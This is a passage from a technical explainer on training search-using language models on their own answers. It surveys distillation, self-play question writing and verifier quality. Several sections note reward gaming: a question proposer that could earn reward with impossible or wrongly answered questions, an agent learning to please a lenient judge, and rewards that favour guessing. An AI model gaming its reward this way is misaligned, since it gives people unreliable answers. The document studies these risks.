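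Preference training needs a different loss. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model, with probabilities p₀, and minimise

L = −log σ(β·log[p(w)/p₀(w)] − β·log[p(l)/p₀(l)])

where w is the preferred answer, l is the rejected one, σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β sets how strongly the method discourages moving away from the starting model. The loss depends only on how the two answers have moved relative to each other. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the probability of 1971 but cuts 1959 to a tenth of what it was. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the right answer has become less likely. The lost probability may have gone to 1990, so developers should check the accuracy of new answers as well as the loss.

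### Stored samples and fresh samples

Developers can have the model write all the answers first, select which to keep, and then train on the stored set. This is simple and lets them audit the data before using it. But the model changes during training, so the stored answers become less like the ones it would write. If the stored search records all come from successful searches, they may also lack examples of what to do after a bad first query, such as one that returns only pages about the 1959 vote.

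The alternative is to have the student, the model in training, write new answers as training proceeds. A verifier can reward these answers, or a teacher can score them token by token. The teacher may be a copy of the same model that can see the retrieved pages. With stored answers from the teacher, the student minimises the average of −log p_student over what the teacher wrote. With fresh answers, it can minimise the average of

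log p_student − log p_teacher

over what the student itself wrote. If the student writes 1959 and the teacher considers that answer very unlikely, the difference is large and training pushes the student away from it.

Fresh sampling corrects the mistakes the student currently makes, but developers have to generate and check answers throughout training. It is also hard to teach the student an answer it never writes this way, whereas developers can include such an answer in a stored set.

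### When the answer is new to the model

Training the model on bare answers could save it from searching for the same fact twice. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how such training affects the rest of a model's knowledge, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

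They first measured which answers the model already knew, using ten different prompts for each question. For each prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the greedy answer was right with every prompt, and "maybe known" if it was right with only some of them. It was "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. Of the questions, 36 per cent were unknown.

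Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size and tested it on questions about other facts. The table gives accuracy after 50 passes through the data and at the best stopping point, which usually came after 5 to 10 passes.

| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
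| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Long training on unknown facts reduced the model's accuracy on highly known test questions from 95.6 per cent at the best stopping point to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so it had learned few of them by the best stopping point. Removing them from the mixed training sets therefore made almost no difference at that point, but it helped considerably with longer training.

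The results fit a simple equation closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, predicted accuracy is 36.4 per cent when the model learns everything and 40.6 per cent when it learns only the known half. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the training set, though the effect was less than half as large.

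One explanation is that the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Another comes from research reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which found that newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. A model that has just memorised 1971 as the answer for one country might then give that year for others.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, also found that training on well-known facts made models more accurate, while training on poorly stored facts led them to miss questions they could otherwise answer. Gekhman and colleagues got the best accuracy from "maybe known" facts, which suggests going slightly beyond the best-known ones, but they tested only one model, on short answers.

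This is a problem for a training loop that uses search, because search helps most on questions the model cannot answer without it, and bare answers to those questions are the most harmful as training data. The Swiss question is a better candidate because a model that already gives 1971 on half its attempts has some information about the date, and training can make it use that information more consistently.

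### Using retrieval to judge answers instead of writing them

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran something close to a single round of this loop, training the model on the answers alone. They had Llama-2 7B write biographies of 500 people, with and without retrieved passages, then trained it on each set separately. They tested it without retrieval on 183 people and automatically scored the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported.

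| Llama-2 7B | Claims supported | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retrieval | 39.1% | 22.0 |
| Original model, with retrieval | 55.4% | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own closed-book biographies | 37.9% | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 23.7 |
| Preference: best over worst of its own biographies | 41.6% | 20.7 |
| Preference: retrieval biographies over its own | 23.5% | 34.9 |

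Retrieval gave a gain g of about 16 points, but distillation retained none of it. The model trained on the more accurate retrieval biographies ended up less accurate than the one trained on its own biographies. Using the retrieval biographies as the preferred answers gave far worse results, perhaps because the model learned to include the same kind of specific detail without having the knowledge to get it right.

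The preference training that worked used the same outside information to choose among the model's own answers. The model wrote several biographies from memory, and an automatic check against reference texts identified the best one, so every training answer was one the model could produce by itself. When Lin and colleagues trained a general assistant built on Llama-2 70B this way, the share of supported claims in its biographies was 5.6 points higher than with standard training, with no loss of helpfulness.

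Tian, Mitchell and colleagues had already obtained larger gains with this approach in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). For each of 296 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred answer. This gave up to 45 comparisons per person, or 13,320 in total, without any human labels. They did the same with answers to questions about 150 medical conditions.

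Another version did not use Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers. The table shows the results for Llama-2 7B on people and conditions that were not in the training set.

| Version | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Share right | Medical answers: right / wrong claims | Share right |
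|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without preferences | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Preferences from Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Preferences from model confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

The model trained with Wikipedia's help made fewer errors and stated more correct facts, so its errors did not fall simply because it said less. The training set covered other people, so the model could not have learned those facts from it. It probably learned to state the kinds of claim it tends to get right. Human checkers confirmed that training raised the share of correct claims in the older Llama-1 model's biographies, from 58 to 85 per cent. The automatic score, which the method optimised, was 92 per cent after training, so it overstated the final accuracy.

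Scoring answers by the model's confidence was less reliable than checking them against Wikipedia. With Llama-1, training on the confidence scores raised medical accuracy only from 63.0 to 64.2 per cent and increased the number of wrong claims. Like majority voting, this method can also reinforce a common misconception.

### Writing a passage into the weights

Developers may still want a model to learn a fact it does not have. Training repeatedly on a single question and answer is a poor way to do this, because the model may learn to respond only to that wording. Developers can instead have the model expand the retrieved passage into many training texts. The model could turn a sentence about the 1971 Swiss referendum into paraphrases, the reverse question ("Which country gave women the federal vote in 1971?") and consequences, such as that Swiss women could not vote in the 1967 federal election.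 Each text needs to be checked separately against the evidence, because the model might also write, falsely, that women could vote in every canton from 1971.

Another method is self-distillation from a prompt. A frozen copy of the model sees the passage and the question, while the student sees only the question and learns to match the frozen copy's probabilities. The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

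average of log[p(answer | passage, question) / p_student(answer | question)]

Suppose the frozen copy gives 97 per cent to 1971, 2 per cent to 1959 and 1 per cent to other answers, while the student gives 50, 45 and 5 per cent. The divergence is about 0.56 nats, and it falls to zero when the student matches all three figures. As with the shares of simulations in Hex, the student learns which answer is best and how plausible the others are. Developers can also include questions unrelated to the passage. Both copies should start with nearly the same probabilities on these questions, so the loss penalises the student for changing its answers to them.

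Both methods still train the model on unfamiliar facts, so developers should test for the damage that Gekhman and colleagues found. They can ask the model about the new facts in wording that was not in the training texts, then retest a sample of facts it knew before. It is probably better to train the model to look up facts that change often or that few people ask about.

### Distilling a skill: translation

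Distillation has worked much better when the model already has the underlying ability but does not use it reliably. Han, Babuschkin and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (2021). GPT-3 models translated poorly when given only an instruction (a zero-shot prompt) and better when the prompt also contained a few example translations (a few-shot prompt). The researchers wanted to train the models to translate well without the examples.

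The full GPT-3 first translated 1,024 sentences in each direction between English and French, with no examples in its prompt. Smaller GPT-3 models then translated four million sentences each way, with three of the full model's translations in each prompt as examples. Finally, each smaller model was fine-tuned on its own translations with the examples removed from the prompts, and the whole process needed no human translations.

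The table gives English-to-French BLEU scores, which measure the overlap of words and phrases with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Parameters | Three examples in the prompt | After distillation, no examples | After 40 rounds of back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.0 | 0.6 | 30.5 |
| 350 million | 7.4 | 9.5 | 36.5 |
| 760 million | 11.9 | 17.7 | 37.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.6 | 22.2 | 39.1 |

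The three larger models translated better after distillation than they had with the examples. Han and colleagues think pretraining had already given them the knowledge of French and that they only needed to learn how to apply it.

The final column comes from back-translation, where the model translates a real French sentence into English and then trains to recover the French from its own English. The English may be clumsy, but the training target is always a sentence that a person wrote, which protects the loop from the model's own errors. Question answering usually lacks this protection, but developers could add something similar by taking a sentence from a reliable page, having the model write a question that the sentence answers, and training the model to find and quote the sentence.

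Fresh samples also worked better in the translation experiments. Han and colleagues found that the benefit of adding more data quickly levelled off when the translations came from earlier versions of the model. They therefore sampled a million new translations in each direction every round, trained the model on them once and then discarded them.

### Distilling slow reasoning

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to train Llama-2-70B-chat to directly give the answers it had reached by slower methods. These methods included rephrasing the question before answering, rewriting it to remove misleading material, and judging an answer on several criteria separately. The researchers ran each method on questions without known answers, kept only the results that passed a consistency check, and deleted the intermediate text before training.

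| Task | Direct answer | Slow method | Direct answer after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Questions with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Agreeing with people about which reply is better | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

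On the last-letter task, the distilled model was more than twice as accurate as the method that produced its training data. This is partly because the researchers kept an answer only if it won a majority vote among eight attempts. Without that filter, accuracy after training was 87.5 per cent. Training on filtered direct answers, without the slow method, gave 69.5 per cent. The task also follows one rule, so correct examples can outweigh scattered mistakes, much as they do in the theorem of Feng and colleagues.

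Distilling the judge could reduce the compute needed for the training loop. The slow method generated about 2,100 tokens for each comparison, while the distilled judge generated four. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies, the distilled judge changed its verdict in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for the slow method. Developers can therefore distil a verifier that uses a lot of compute, as well as the model that answers.

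Distillation failed on the maths problems. The model trained on 7,461 majority answers, of which 57 per cent were right. After training, it solved only 7 per cent of new problems when it answered without writing out its reasoning. The wrong answers in the training data cannot explain most of this failure, because a model that had learned to reproduce the slow method's results would have scored far higher. These problems need several calculations in sequence, and the model apparently could not do them all before writing the first token of its answer.

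A similar limit probably applies to questions that combine many retrieved facts. Subtracting 1971 from 1990 takes one short step, but comparing voting dates across a dozen countries may require written working, which should then be included in the training target. *Thinking Fast, Anywhere* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to make routine choices from a fixed list and to pass a choice to a slower model when its confidence is too low.

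### Putting together the training set

These results suggest choosing the training target separately for each question. Developers can ask the model each question several times without search, then sort the questions by how its replies compare with the kept answer.

| Closed-book replies that match the kept answer | Suitable target |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | A small number of bare answers |
| Some | Bare answer, or a preference between closed-book drafts |
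| None | Answer with evidence or search record, and "I don't know" when search is unavailable |

Gekhman and colleagues found that using fewer than ten prompts made the sorting less accurate, so sorting by a handful of replies is only approximate. Their method also compared replies with correct answers, whereas the answer kept in the training loop may be false. If the verifier wrongly kept 1990 and the model never gives that year from memory, the question falls into the last row and the error stays out of the bare answers. A common misconception such as 1959 would still get into them, because the model often gives it.

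Even after sorting, an easy question may yield 50 kept drafts and a hard one only two, which gives the easy question 25 times as much weight. Developers can limit each question to one or two drafts and remove questions that differ only in wording. Duplicates also act like extra passes through the data, and repeated training turned unknown facts from nearly harmless into damaging. Developers must also remove near-copies of the test questions, or the test will measure memory of the training set.

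Adding human-written text can help, depending on the kind of text. Lin and colleagues used human replies for creative and conversational requests, but the model's own answers for requests that depended on facts, because human replies could contain facts the model lacked. Han and colleagues took half of their sentences for back-translation from an additional collection of human writing. This raised English-to-French scores by about 2 to 4 points when they had started with translations from the full GPT-3.

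Each round, developers can continue training the current model or retrain the base model on the kept answers from all rounds. Yu and colleagues usually continued from the current weights, which takes less compute. Restarting makes mistakes easier to undo. If an audit finds that the wrong answer 1959 entered the data two rounds ago, developers can delete it and restart from the base model, which was never trained on it. Deleting it without restarting would leave its effect on the current model. Restarting also keeps repeated training on old data from accumulating across rounds, but it cannot remove errors that earlier models passed on through their answers.

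The training set should include some questions where the right response is to decline. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". The trained model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong after ordinary training. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses k points, the model that sometimes declined scores higher whenever k is above about 0.2. After 50 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the questions it answered was still 61.8 per cent, while the ordinary model's had fallen to 38.8 per cent.

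The label "I don't know" marks questions that one model can't answer at one time. After a round of training, the model may be able to answer some of the questions with that label, so developers need to sort them again before the next round.

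## What happened when search-using models were trained on their own work

Several research groups have trained search-using models on the models' own output, and the meaning of their results depends on how they decided which answers were right. Some groups compared the model's answers with answers people had already written, while others relied on a larger model. Both methods can improve a model a great deal, but part of the improvement comes from knowledge the model did not find for itself. A model bootstraps in the strict sense only if its answers are checked against the documents it used to write the questions, or by its own judgement.

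### An agent that ranked its own steps

The experiment closest to the original proposal, *ReST Meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023), used no correct answers. It built a search agent from PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. The agent decides whether it needs more information, searches, summarises the results, and repeats this up to ten times. It then writes an answer that cites its sources, checks whether the answer is relevant and supported by the retrieved text, and revises it if necessary.

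At each step the agent wrote four versions and continued with the one it found most probable. For the training set, an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L ranked the four versions, and the top one became the training example. The 2,000 questions came from HotpotQA and three collections of Reddit questions, including ELI5. The researchers trained on each step separately, so a sensible search query could be a useful example even if the agent's final answer was wrong.

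In the first round, PaLM 2-L was fine-tuned on one run per question. The improved model then produced four runs per question for the second round. Two smaller models, PaLM 2-S and PaLM 2-XS, were also trained on the large model's runs. The table gives accuracy on Bamboogle, averaged over ten attempts at its 125 questions.

| Model | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
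| PaLM 2-L | 70.3% | 74.0% | 76.1% |
| PaLM 2-S | – | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PaLM 2-XS | – | 54.4% | 65.9% |

The smaller models have no starting score because they could not follow the agent's prompts reliably. PaLM 2-L also graded the answers, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 across a range of agents.

The large model's gain of 5.8 points is about seven questions. The scores are averages over ten attempts, so luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the gain. But the researchers had also used Bamboogle to choose settings such as when to stop training, so they wrote 100 new questions, called BamTwoogle, and had people grade one attempt by each model. The large model's score rose from 68 to 74 per cent, which agrees with the Bamboogle result, although a difference of six questions could easily be chance.

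The smallest model, with about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest, scored 67.2 per cent in human grading on Bamboogle after the second round, close to the original large model's 68.8 per cent. On BamTwoogle it scored 63 per cent, five points below the original large model. The small models learned from a stronger model, so only the large model's gain counts as bootstrapping.

The small models' results, however, are good evidence that the second round's training data was better. PaLM 2-XS scored 54.4 per cent after training on 2,000 runs from the first round, and 63.4 per cent after training on 2,000 from the second. Using all 8,000 second-round runs raised its score only to 65.9 per cent.

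Filtering the training data by hand did not improve the model's score in a pilot with 500 runs. Aksitov and colleagues removed about 30 per cent of the training steps because they contained unhelpful queries, poor summaries or other faults. PaLM 2-XS scored 44.7 per cent when trained on the remaining steps and 47.2 per cent when trained on all of them, a small difference relative to the variation between attempts. The researchers suggest that filtering left too few examples for the model to learn the prompt format, and that many bad steps remained visible in the histories of later steps.

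### Learning from known answers

Most search agents learn from questions whose answers are already known. The model searches and answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful runs more likely. This combines selection and training in a single process. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several runs for each question and compares their rewards. In its standard form, run i receives the advantage

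A_i = (r_i − average r) / standard deviation of r

where r_i is its reward. Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one run in five is right and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the right run has an advantage of 2 and each wrong run has −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the answers teach the model nothing.

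Search-R1, from 2025, is the usual point of comparison for these agents. Its developers gave Qwen2.5 models a Wikipedia search tool and trained them by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) lists its average score on seven question-answering sets as 32.7 per cent with 3 billion parameters and 38.4 per cent with 7 billion. Without this training, models of the same sizes scored 27.0 and 30.4 per cent when given retrieved passages. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference text exactly.

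Later agents searched the live web. One of them, DeepResearcher, chooses which pages to open. *EvolveSearch* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for DeepResearcher. One rewarded word overlap with the reference answer, and the other rewarded answers that a larger model judged correct. The second gave higher accuracy on the kinds of question used in training (73.2 against 69.5 per cent) but lower accuracy on other question sets (50.3 against 51.6 per cent).

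EvolveSearch alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected runs. Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used 8,000 public questions with known answers in each of three rounds. The model attempted each question 16 times, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its answers with the correct ones. An answer in the right format earned 0.5 points, plus another 0.5 if it was correct.

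After each round of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues kept only runs with rewards of at least 0.7, which meant correct answers in the right format. For each question they kept the run with the most searches, then chose the 2,000 runs with the most searches from all rounds so far. They fine-tuned the original model on these runs and started the next round from the fine-tuned model.

The table compares this method with reinforcement learning alone on the same questions. The model trained on questions from the "familiar" sets but not from the "new" ones.

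| Version | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted search agent, no training | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| EvolveSearch, round 1 | 74.2% | 51.5% |
| EvolveSearch, round 2 | 75.1% | 53.6% |
| EvolveSearch, round 3 | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Reinforcement learning alone, round 3 | 73.8% | 53.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, when both methods scored about the same. The prompted agent's score comes from an earlier study with a somewhat different setup, so the size of the initial jump is uncertain. By the third round, fine-tuning on selected runs had put EvolveSearch 2.4 points ahead on familiar sets but only 0.5 points ahead on new ones.

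The same 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge supplied the training rewards and graded the tests, so the model could have learned to write answers that this judge overrated. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the final model scored 67.4 per cent on familiar test sets and 41.6 per cent on new ones. The gap between the two judges' scores was nearly as large after the first round, so the Qwen judge was probably more lenient throughout. There is little sign that later rounds taught the model to exploit it.

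*Search-E1* (2026) alternates outcome-based reinforcement learning with self-distillation. At one model size, average exact-match accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent after the first round of reinforcement learning to 43.8 per cent after the third round of self-distillation. At another size it rose from 45.1 to 48.0 per cent over two full cycles. These gains are similar to those in the later EvolveSearch rounds but small compared with what a model can gain when it first learns to search.

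### Writing questions for known answers

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so several groups have had models write their own questions. In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) had a single model play two roles, the proposer and the solver. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver then tries to find the answer by searching.

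The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so the proposer earns more by writing harder questions. It could exploit this reward by writing impossible questions or questions with wrong stated answers. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues first give the solver all the passages the proposer found. If the solver cannot reach the stated answer from them, they discard the question.

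Some bad questions pass this check. After finding biographies of five people, the proposer might generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The solver can answer it from those five biographies, but someone searching the whole web can't tell which people it refers to. The researchers therefore mixed in four unrelated passages from other searches, which made such questions harder to answer.

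They tested the check with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table averages three sets of mostly single-fact questions and four sets of multi-hop questions.

| Version | Single-fact questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| Trained without the check | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Trained with the check, no unrelated passages | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| Trained with the check, four unrelated passages | 60.0% | 41.6% |

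Training without the check gave almost no improvement, which is unusually direct evidence that the loop depends on its verifier. The model was its own verifier, and verifying was easier because it only had to read the evidence. The best number of unrelated passages is less certain. One passage gave a lower multi-hop score than none, and seven gave a lower score still, so some of the differences may be noise.

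Overall accuracy rose from 41.5 to 49.5 per cent when both the proposer and the solver learned, but only to 44.2 per cent when the proposer stayed fixed. With a fixed proposer, the solver was soon answering about 90 per cent of the training questions, which had apparently become too easy to teach it much. Its scores on two test sets rose and then fell.

The method also improved models that developers had already trained to search. Search-R1's average rose from 53.9 to 55.7 per cent. This gain is close to the margin of error, because the tests used only 500 questions from most sets, but the score rose on all seven sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Base gained the most, rising from 22.3 to 48.7 per cent. Much of this probably came from learning to use the search tool and give answers in the expected form, because the version already trained to follow instructions ended only slightly higher.

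The answers given to the proposer came from public training sets, so people had already chosen suitable short answers. This was therefore not quite the "training without supervision" that Lu and colleagues describe. Still, a name or date without its question gives the model very little information. The retrieved passages supplied most of the information about whether a question and its answer belonged together.

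### Writing questions from documents

In Dr. Zero, the proposer invents the answers as well as the questions. It receives a document and a specified number of hops, and makes one search for each hop after the first. In a one-hop example, the question was which university the Australian businessman Robert Holmes à Court graduated from in 1962, and the answer in the source document was Massey University. By default, 60 per cent of the questions required two to four hops. The proposer and solver started as copies of the same Qwen2.5 model, and both searched Wikipedia.

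The solver attempts each question five times. If k of the n attempts match the proposer's answer, the proposer earns

(n − k) / (n − 1) when 0 < k < n

and nothing if all or none match. It can also earn up to 0.5 points for using the correct format. With five attempts, one match earns the full point for difficulty, and four matches earn 0.25.

This reward discourages questions that nobody can answer, but it can favor false answers. Suppose the proposer misreads a passage and gives 1959 as the answer to the question about Swiss women. If four attempts find 1971 and one gives 1959, the proposer receives the highest possible reward for difficulty. If it had correctly given 1971, it would have earned only 0.25. In the solver's training, the attempt that gave 1959 gets an advantage of 2, and each attempt that gave 1971 gets −0.5. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not eliminate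 wrong or ambiguous answers.

The solver improved anyway. The table gives average exact-match accuracy on the same seven sets they used for Search-R1.

| Version | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, no training | 27.0% | 30.4% |
| Dr. Zero, round 1 | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Dr. Zero, round 2 | 31.9% | 37.2% |
| Dr. Zero, round 3 | 32.6% | 36.0% |
| Search-R1, trained on known answers | 32.7% | 38.4% |

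On average, Dr. Zero nearly matched Search-R1, an agent trained on known answers, which suggests that documents can replace much of the human labelling for short factual questions. The smaller Dr. Zero model beat Search-R1 on the three single-fact sets, averaging 46.7 per cent to 40.8 per cent, but trailed it on the multi-hop sets, averaging 22.0 per cent to 26.6 per cent.

The proposer needed a document to start from. When Yue and colleagues removed it, the small model's average after one round fell from 30.4 to 24.5 per cent. They also added search tools to two earlier methods in which models invent their own questions. More than 93 per cent of the questions from both methods needed only one hop, and models trained with these methods averaged 23.3 and 25.6 per cent. A document seems to give the proposer more varied material as well as evidence for its answers.

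The training took fairly little compute. For the small model, one round took about four hours for the proposer and three for the solver on a machine with eight H100 chips. The proposer wrote one question per document, whereas standard GRPO would have required it to write four and the solver to attempt each one.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removed the solver's search tool. One model reads a document and writes a question and answer from it, then tries to answer such questions without seeing any documents. Access to the document is a form of amplification, because the model is better informed when it writes the questions than when it answers them. Training on the answers is then close to distilling grounded answers into closed-book ones.

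The question writer's reward is highest when half of the eight attempts succeed. This favors questions the model can sometimes answer from memory, like the "maybe known" facts that worked best for Gekhman and colleagues. SPICE is therefore better suited to improving the reliability of a model's existing knowledge and reasoning than to teaching it unfamiliar facts.

Liu and colleagues trained models on 20,000 documents and tested them on 11 sets of mathematics and general reasoning problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 35.8 to 44.9 per cent, and Qwen3-8B-Base from 43.0 to 48.7 per cent. Two models from another family gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.9 per cent when trained with documents and 40.7 per cent when trained without them, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the documents.

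Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 43.0 per cent, short of this result, when a stronger but fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. The question writer being trained changed its questions over time. For example, given a passage about the solar system, it first asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage stated. Much later, it used the same passage to write a problem about an alien planet's eclipses that required several calculations.

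Such questions are harder to verify because the passage can confirm a distance but not that the calculation in a newly invented question leads to it. Lu and colleagues test whether it does by having the model answer the question with the evidence provided, while SPICE relies more on the question writer to get the calculation right.

The researchers also disagree about how hard the questions should be. Liu and colleagues got 44.9 per cent with a reward that peaked at a 50 per cent success rate, and 40.7 per cent with one that kept rising as success fell. Dr. Zero did slightly better with a reward that peaked at a 20 per cent success rate than with one that peaked near 50 per cent. The best difficulty may depend on whether the model can search, since searching lets it answer questions it could not answer from memory.

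A question can have a low success rate without needing much searching. The solver may fail because the wording is unclear, or because the answer is obscure even though it is on the first page the solver opens. *SearchMaster* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Dr. Zero, and also warns about questions that only appear to need several hops. Its own self-play method explicitly accounts for how the proposer gathers evidence and how the solver uses its tools.

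### Where the truth came from

The table groups the main results by the source of truth. The tests and graders differ, so the gains can't be used to rank the methods. For Search-R1 and Dr. Zero, the starting score is for an untrained model given retrieved passages.

| Source of truth | Loop and starting model | Source of questions | Verifier | Rounds | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
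| Known answers | Search-R1, Qwen2.5 7B | Existing questions | Comparison with known answers | Continuous | 30.4% → 38.4% |
| Known answers | EvolveSearch, Qwen2.5 7B | Public training sets | 72B model comparing with known answers | 3 | 51.2% → 76.2% on familiar sets |
| Known answers and retrieved documents | Search Self-play, Qwen2.5 7B | The model, from public answers | The model reading the evidence | Continuous | 41.5% → 49.5% |
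| Stronger model | ReST meets ReAct, PaLM 2-XS | HotpotQA and Reddit | Ranking by PaLM 2-L | 2 | 54.4% after round 1 → 65.9% |
| Source documents | Dr. Zero, Qwen2.5 3B | The model, from Wikipedia | Match with the proposer's answer | 3 | 27.0% → 32.6% |
| Source documents | SPICE, Qwen3 4B | The model, from web documents | Match with the answer taken from the document | Continuous | 35.8% → 44.9% |
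| Own judgement | ReST meets ReAct, PaLM 2-L | HotpotQA and Reddit | Ranking by a version of the same model | 2 | 70.3% → 76.1% |

Only the last three rows show bootstrapping in the strict sense. All three show improvement, but each had some outside help. People wrote Wikipedia and the other documents, and Google had already instruction-tuned the model that ranked PaLM 2-L's steps. Wikipedia is also fairly reliable. A proposer that reads the open web would find more false statements, and a solver with the same search tool could find the same ones and agree with the proposer.

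### What the tests measure

Most of these tests use short questions with one accepted answer, which makes them easy to score but leaves out much of what people want from a search tool. Exact-match scoring is especially strict and marks "7 February 1971" as wrong if the reference answer is "1971". A model can therefore gain points by learning the expected wording without finding more facts.

The grading method can change a score by more than most of these training loops did. Yue and colleagues list the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 at 38.4 per cent with exact matching, while Lu and colleagues measured 53.9 per cent on samples from the same seven datasets with a language model as the judge. The two evaluations may have used different versions of Search-R1, but the gap shows why scores from different papers should not be compared directly.

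Long answers and disputed questions receive much less attention. ReST meets ReAct took three-quarters of its training questions from Reddit, where many questions have no single right answer, but its main test consisted of two-hop questions, such as what the third-fastest bird's top speed is. An agent could get better at these without getting better at explaining, for example, why historians disagree.

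The agent in ReST meets ReAct also cites its sources, but the reported scores measure only whether its answers are correct. Its two self-checks raised Bamboogle accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 1 point for most models. That gain doesn't show whether the citations became more accurate, because an agent could receive full marks for giving the right date while citing a page that doesn't mention it.

The rewards encourage guessing, as ordinary test scores do. EvolveSearch's grading instructions accept an answer that names Barack Obama's daughters even if the model adds that it is not sure, but reject an answer in which the model says it doesn't know the names.

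In Dr. Zero, the solver's probabilities became much more concentrated on particular outputs during the first round. Yue and colleagues interpret this as growing confidence that comes with better reasoning, but it could also be overconfidence. Eisenstein and colleagues' collaborative self-play experiment did measure whether hedges matched accuracy after training, but it used known answers for its reward.

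## Whether gains and good behaviour last over repeated rounds

One successful round does not show that later rounds will help too. Among the search agents, later rounds usually added much less than the first, and the 7-billion-parameter Dr. Zero model lost accuracy in its third round. Another round helps only if it gives the model something it did not already have and the verifier catches the mistakes left by earlier rounds.

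### Where new information comes from

*Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), a forum post, describes a model that writes short stories, trains on the good ones and repeats. harsimony expected improvement to stop once the filter could no longer tell good stories from very good ones. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, commented that this focus on the filter was too narrow and preferred to ask where the new information was coming from.

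In Go, the new information comes from the rules. A program can play out any position and see who wins, so more computation keeps producing facts the network lacked. French has no rules that a program can run in this way, and the sample translations in Han and colleagues' experiment contained very little information about the language. Gwern's explanation for why they helped so much is that pretraining had left the smaller models with many possible ways to respond to the prompt. On this account, good translation was one of the more likely responses but not the most likely, and fine-tuning made it the most likely.

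Gwern thinks training a model on its own answers works only once, apart from some tidying up in later rounds. A model cannot work out the gender of a French noun by thinking for longer if its training never gave it a hint. Training on majority votes adds no information either. Search can supply facts the model lacks, but it also stops adding much if every round uses the same questions and the same pages.

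harsimony replied that a filter can run out of information too. A Go player that always beats a random opponent learns nothing more from winning. Gwern answered that results are not the only thing to learn from: a superhuman opponent that wins every game still shows the loser about 80 excellent moves per game. For a search-using model, the verdict on an answer is like the result of the game, and the retrieved passage is like the moves. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.3 bits when 95 per cent of drafts pass. A passage can state the right date and explain why people confuse it with another.

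### Two rounds with an imperfect verifier

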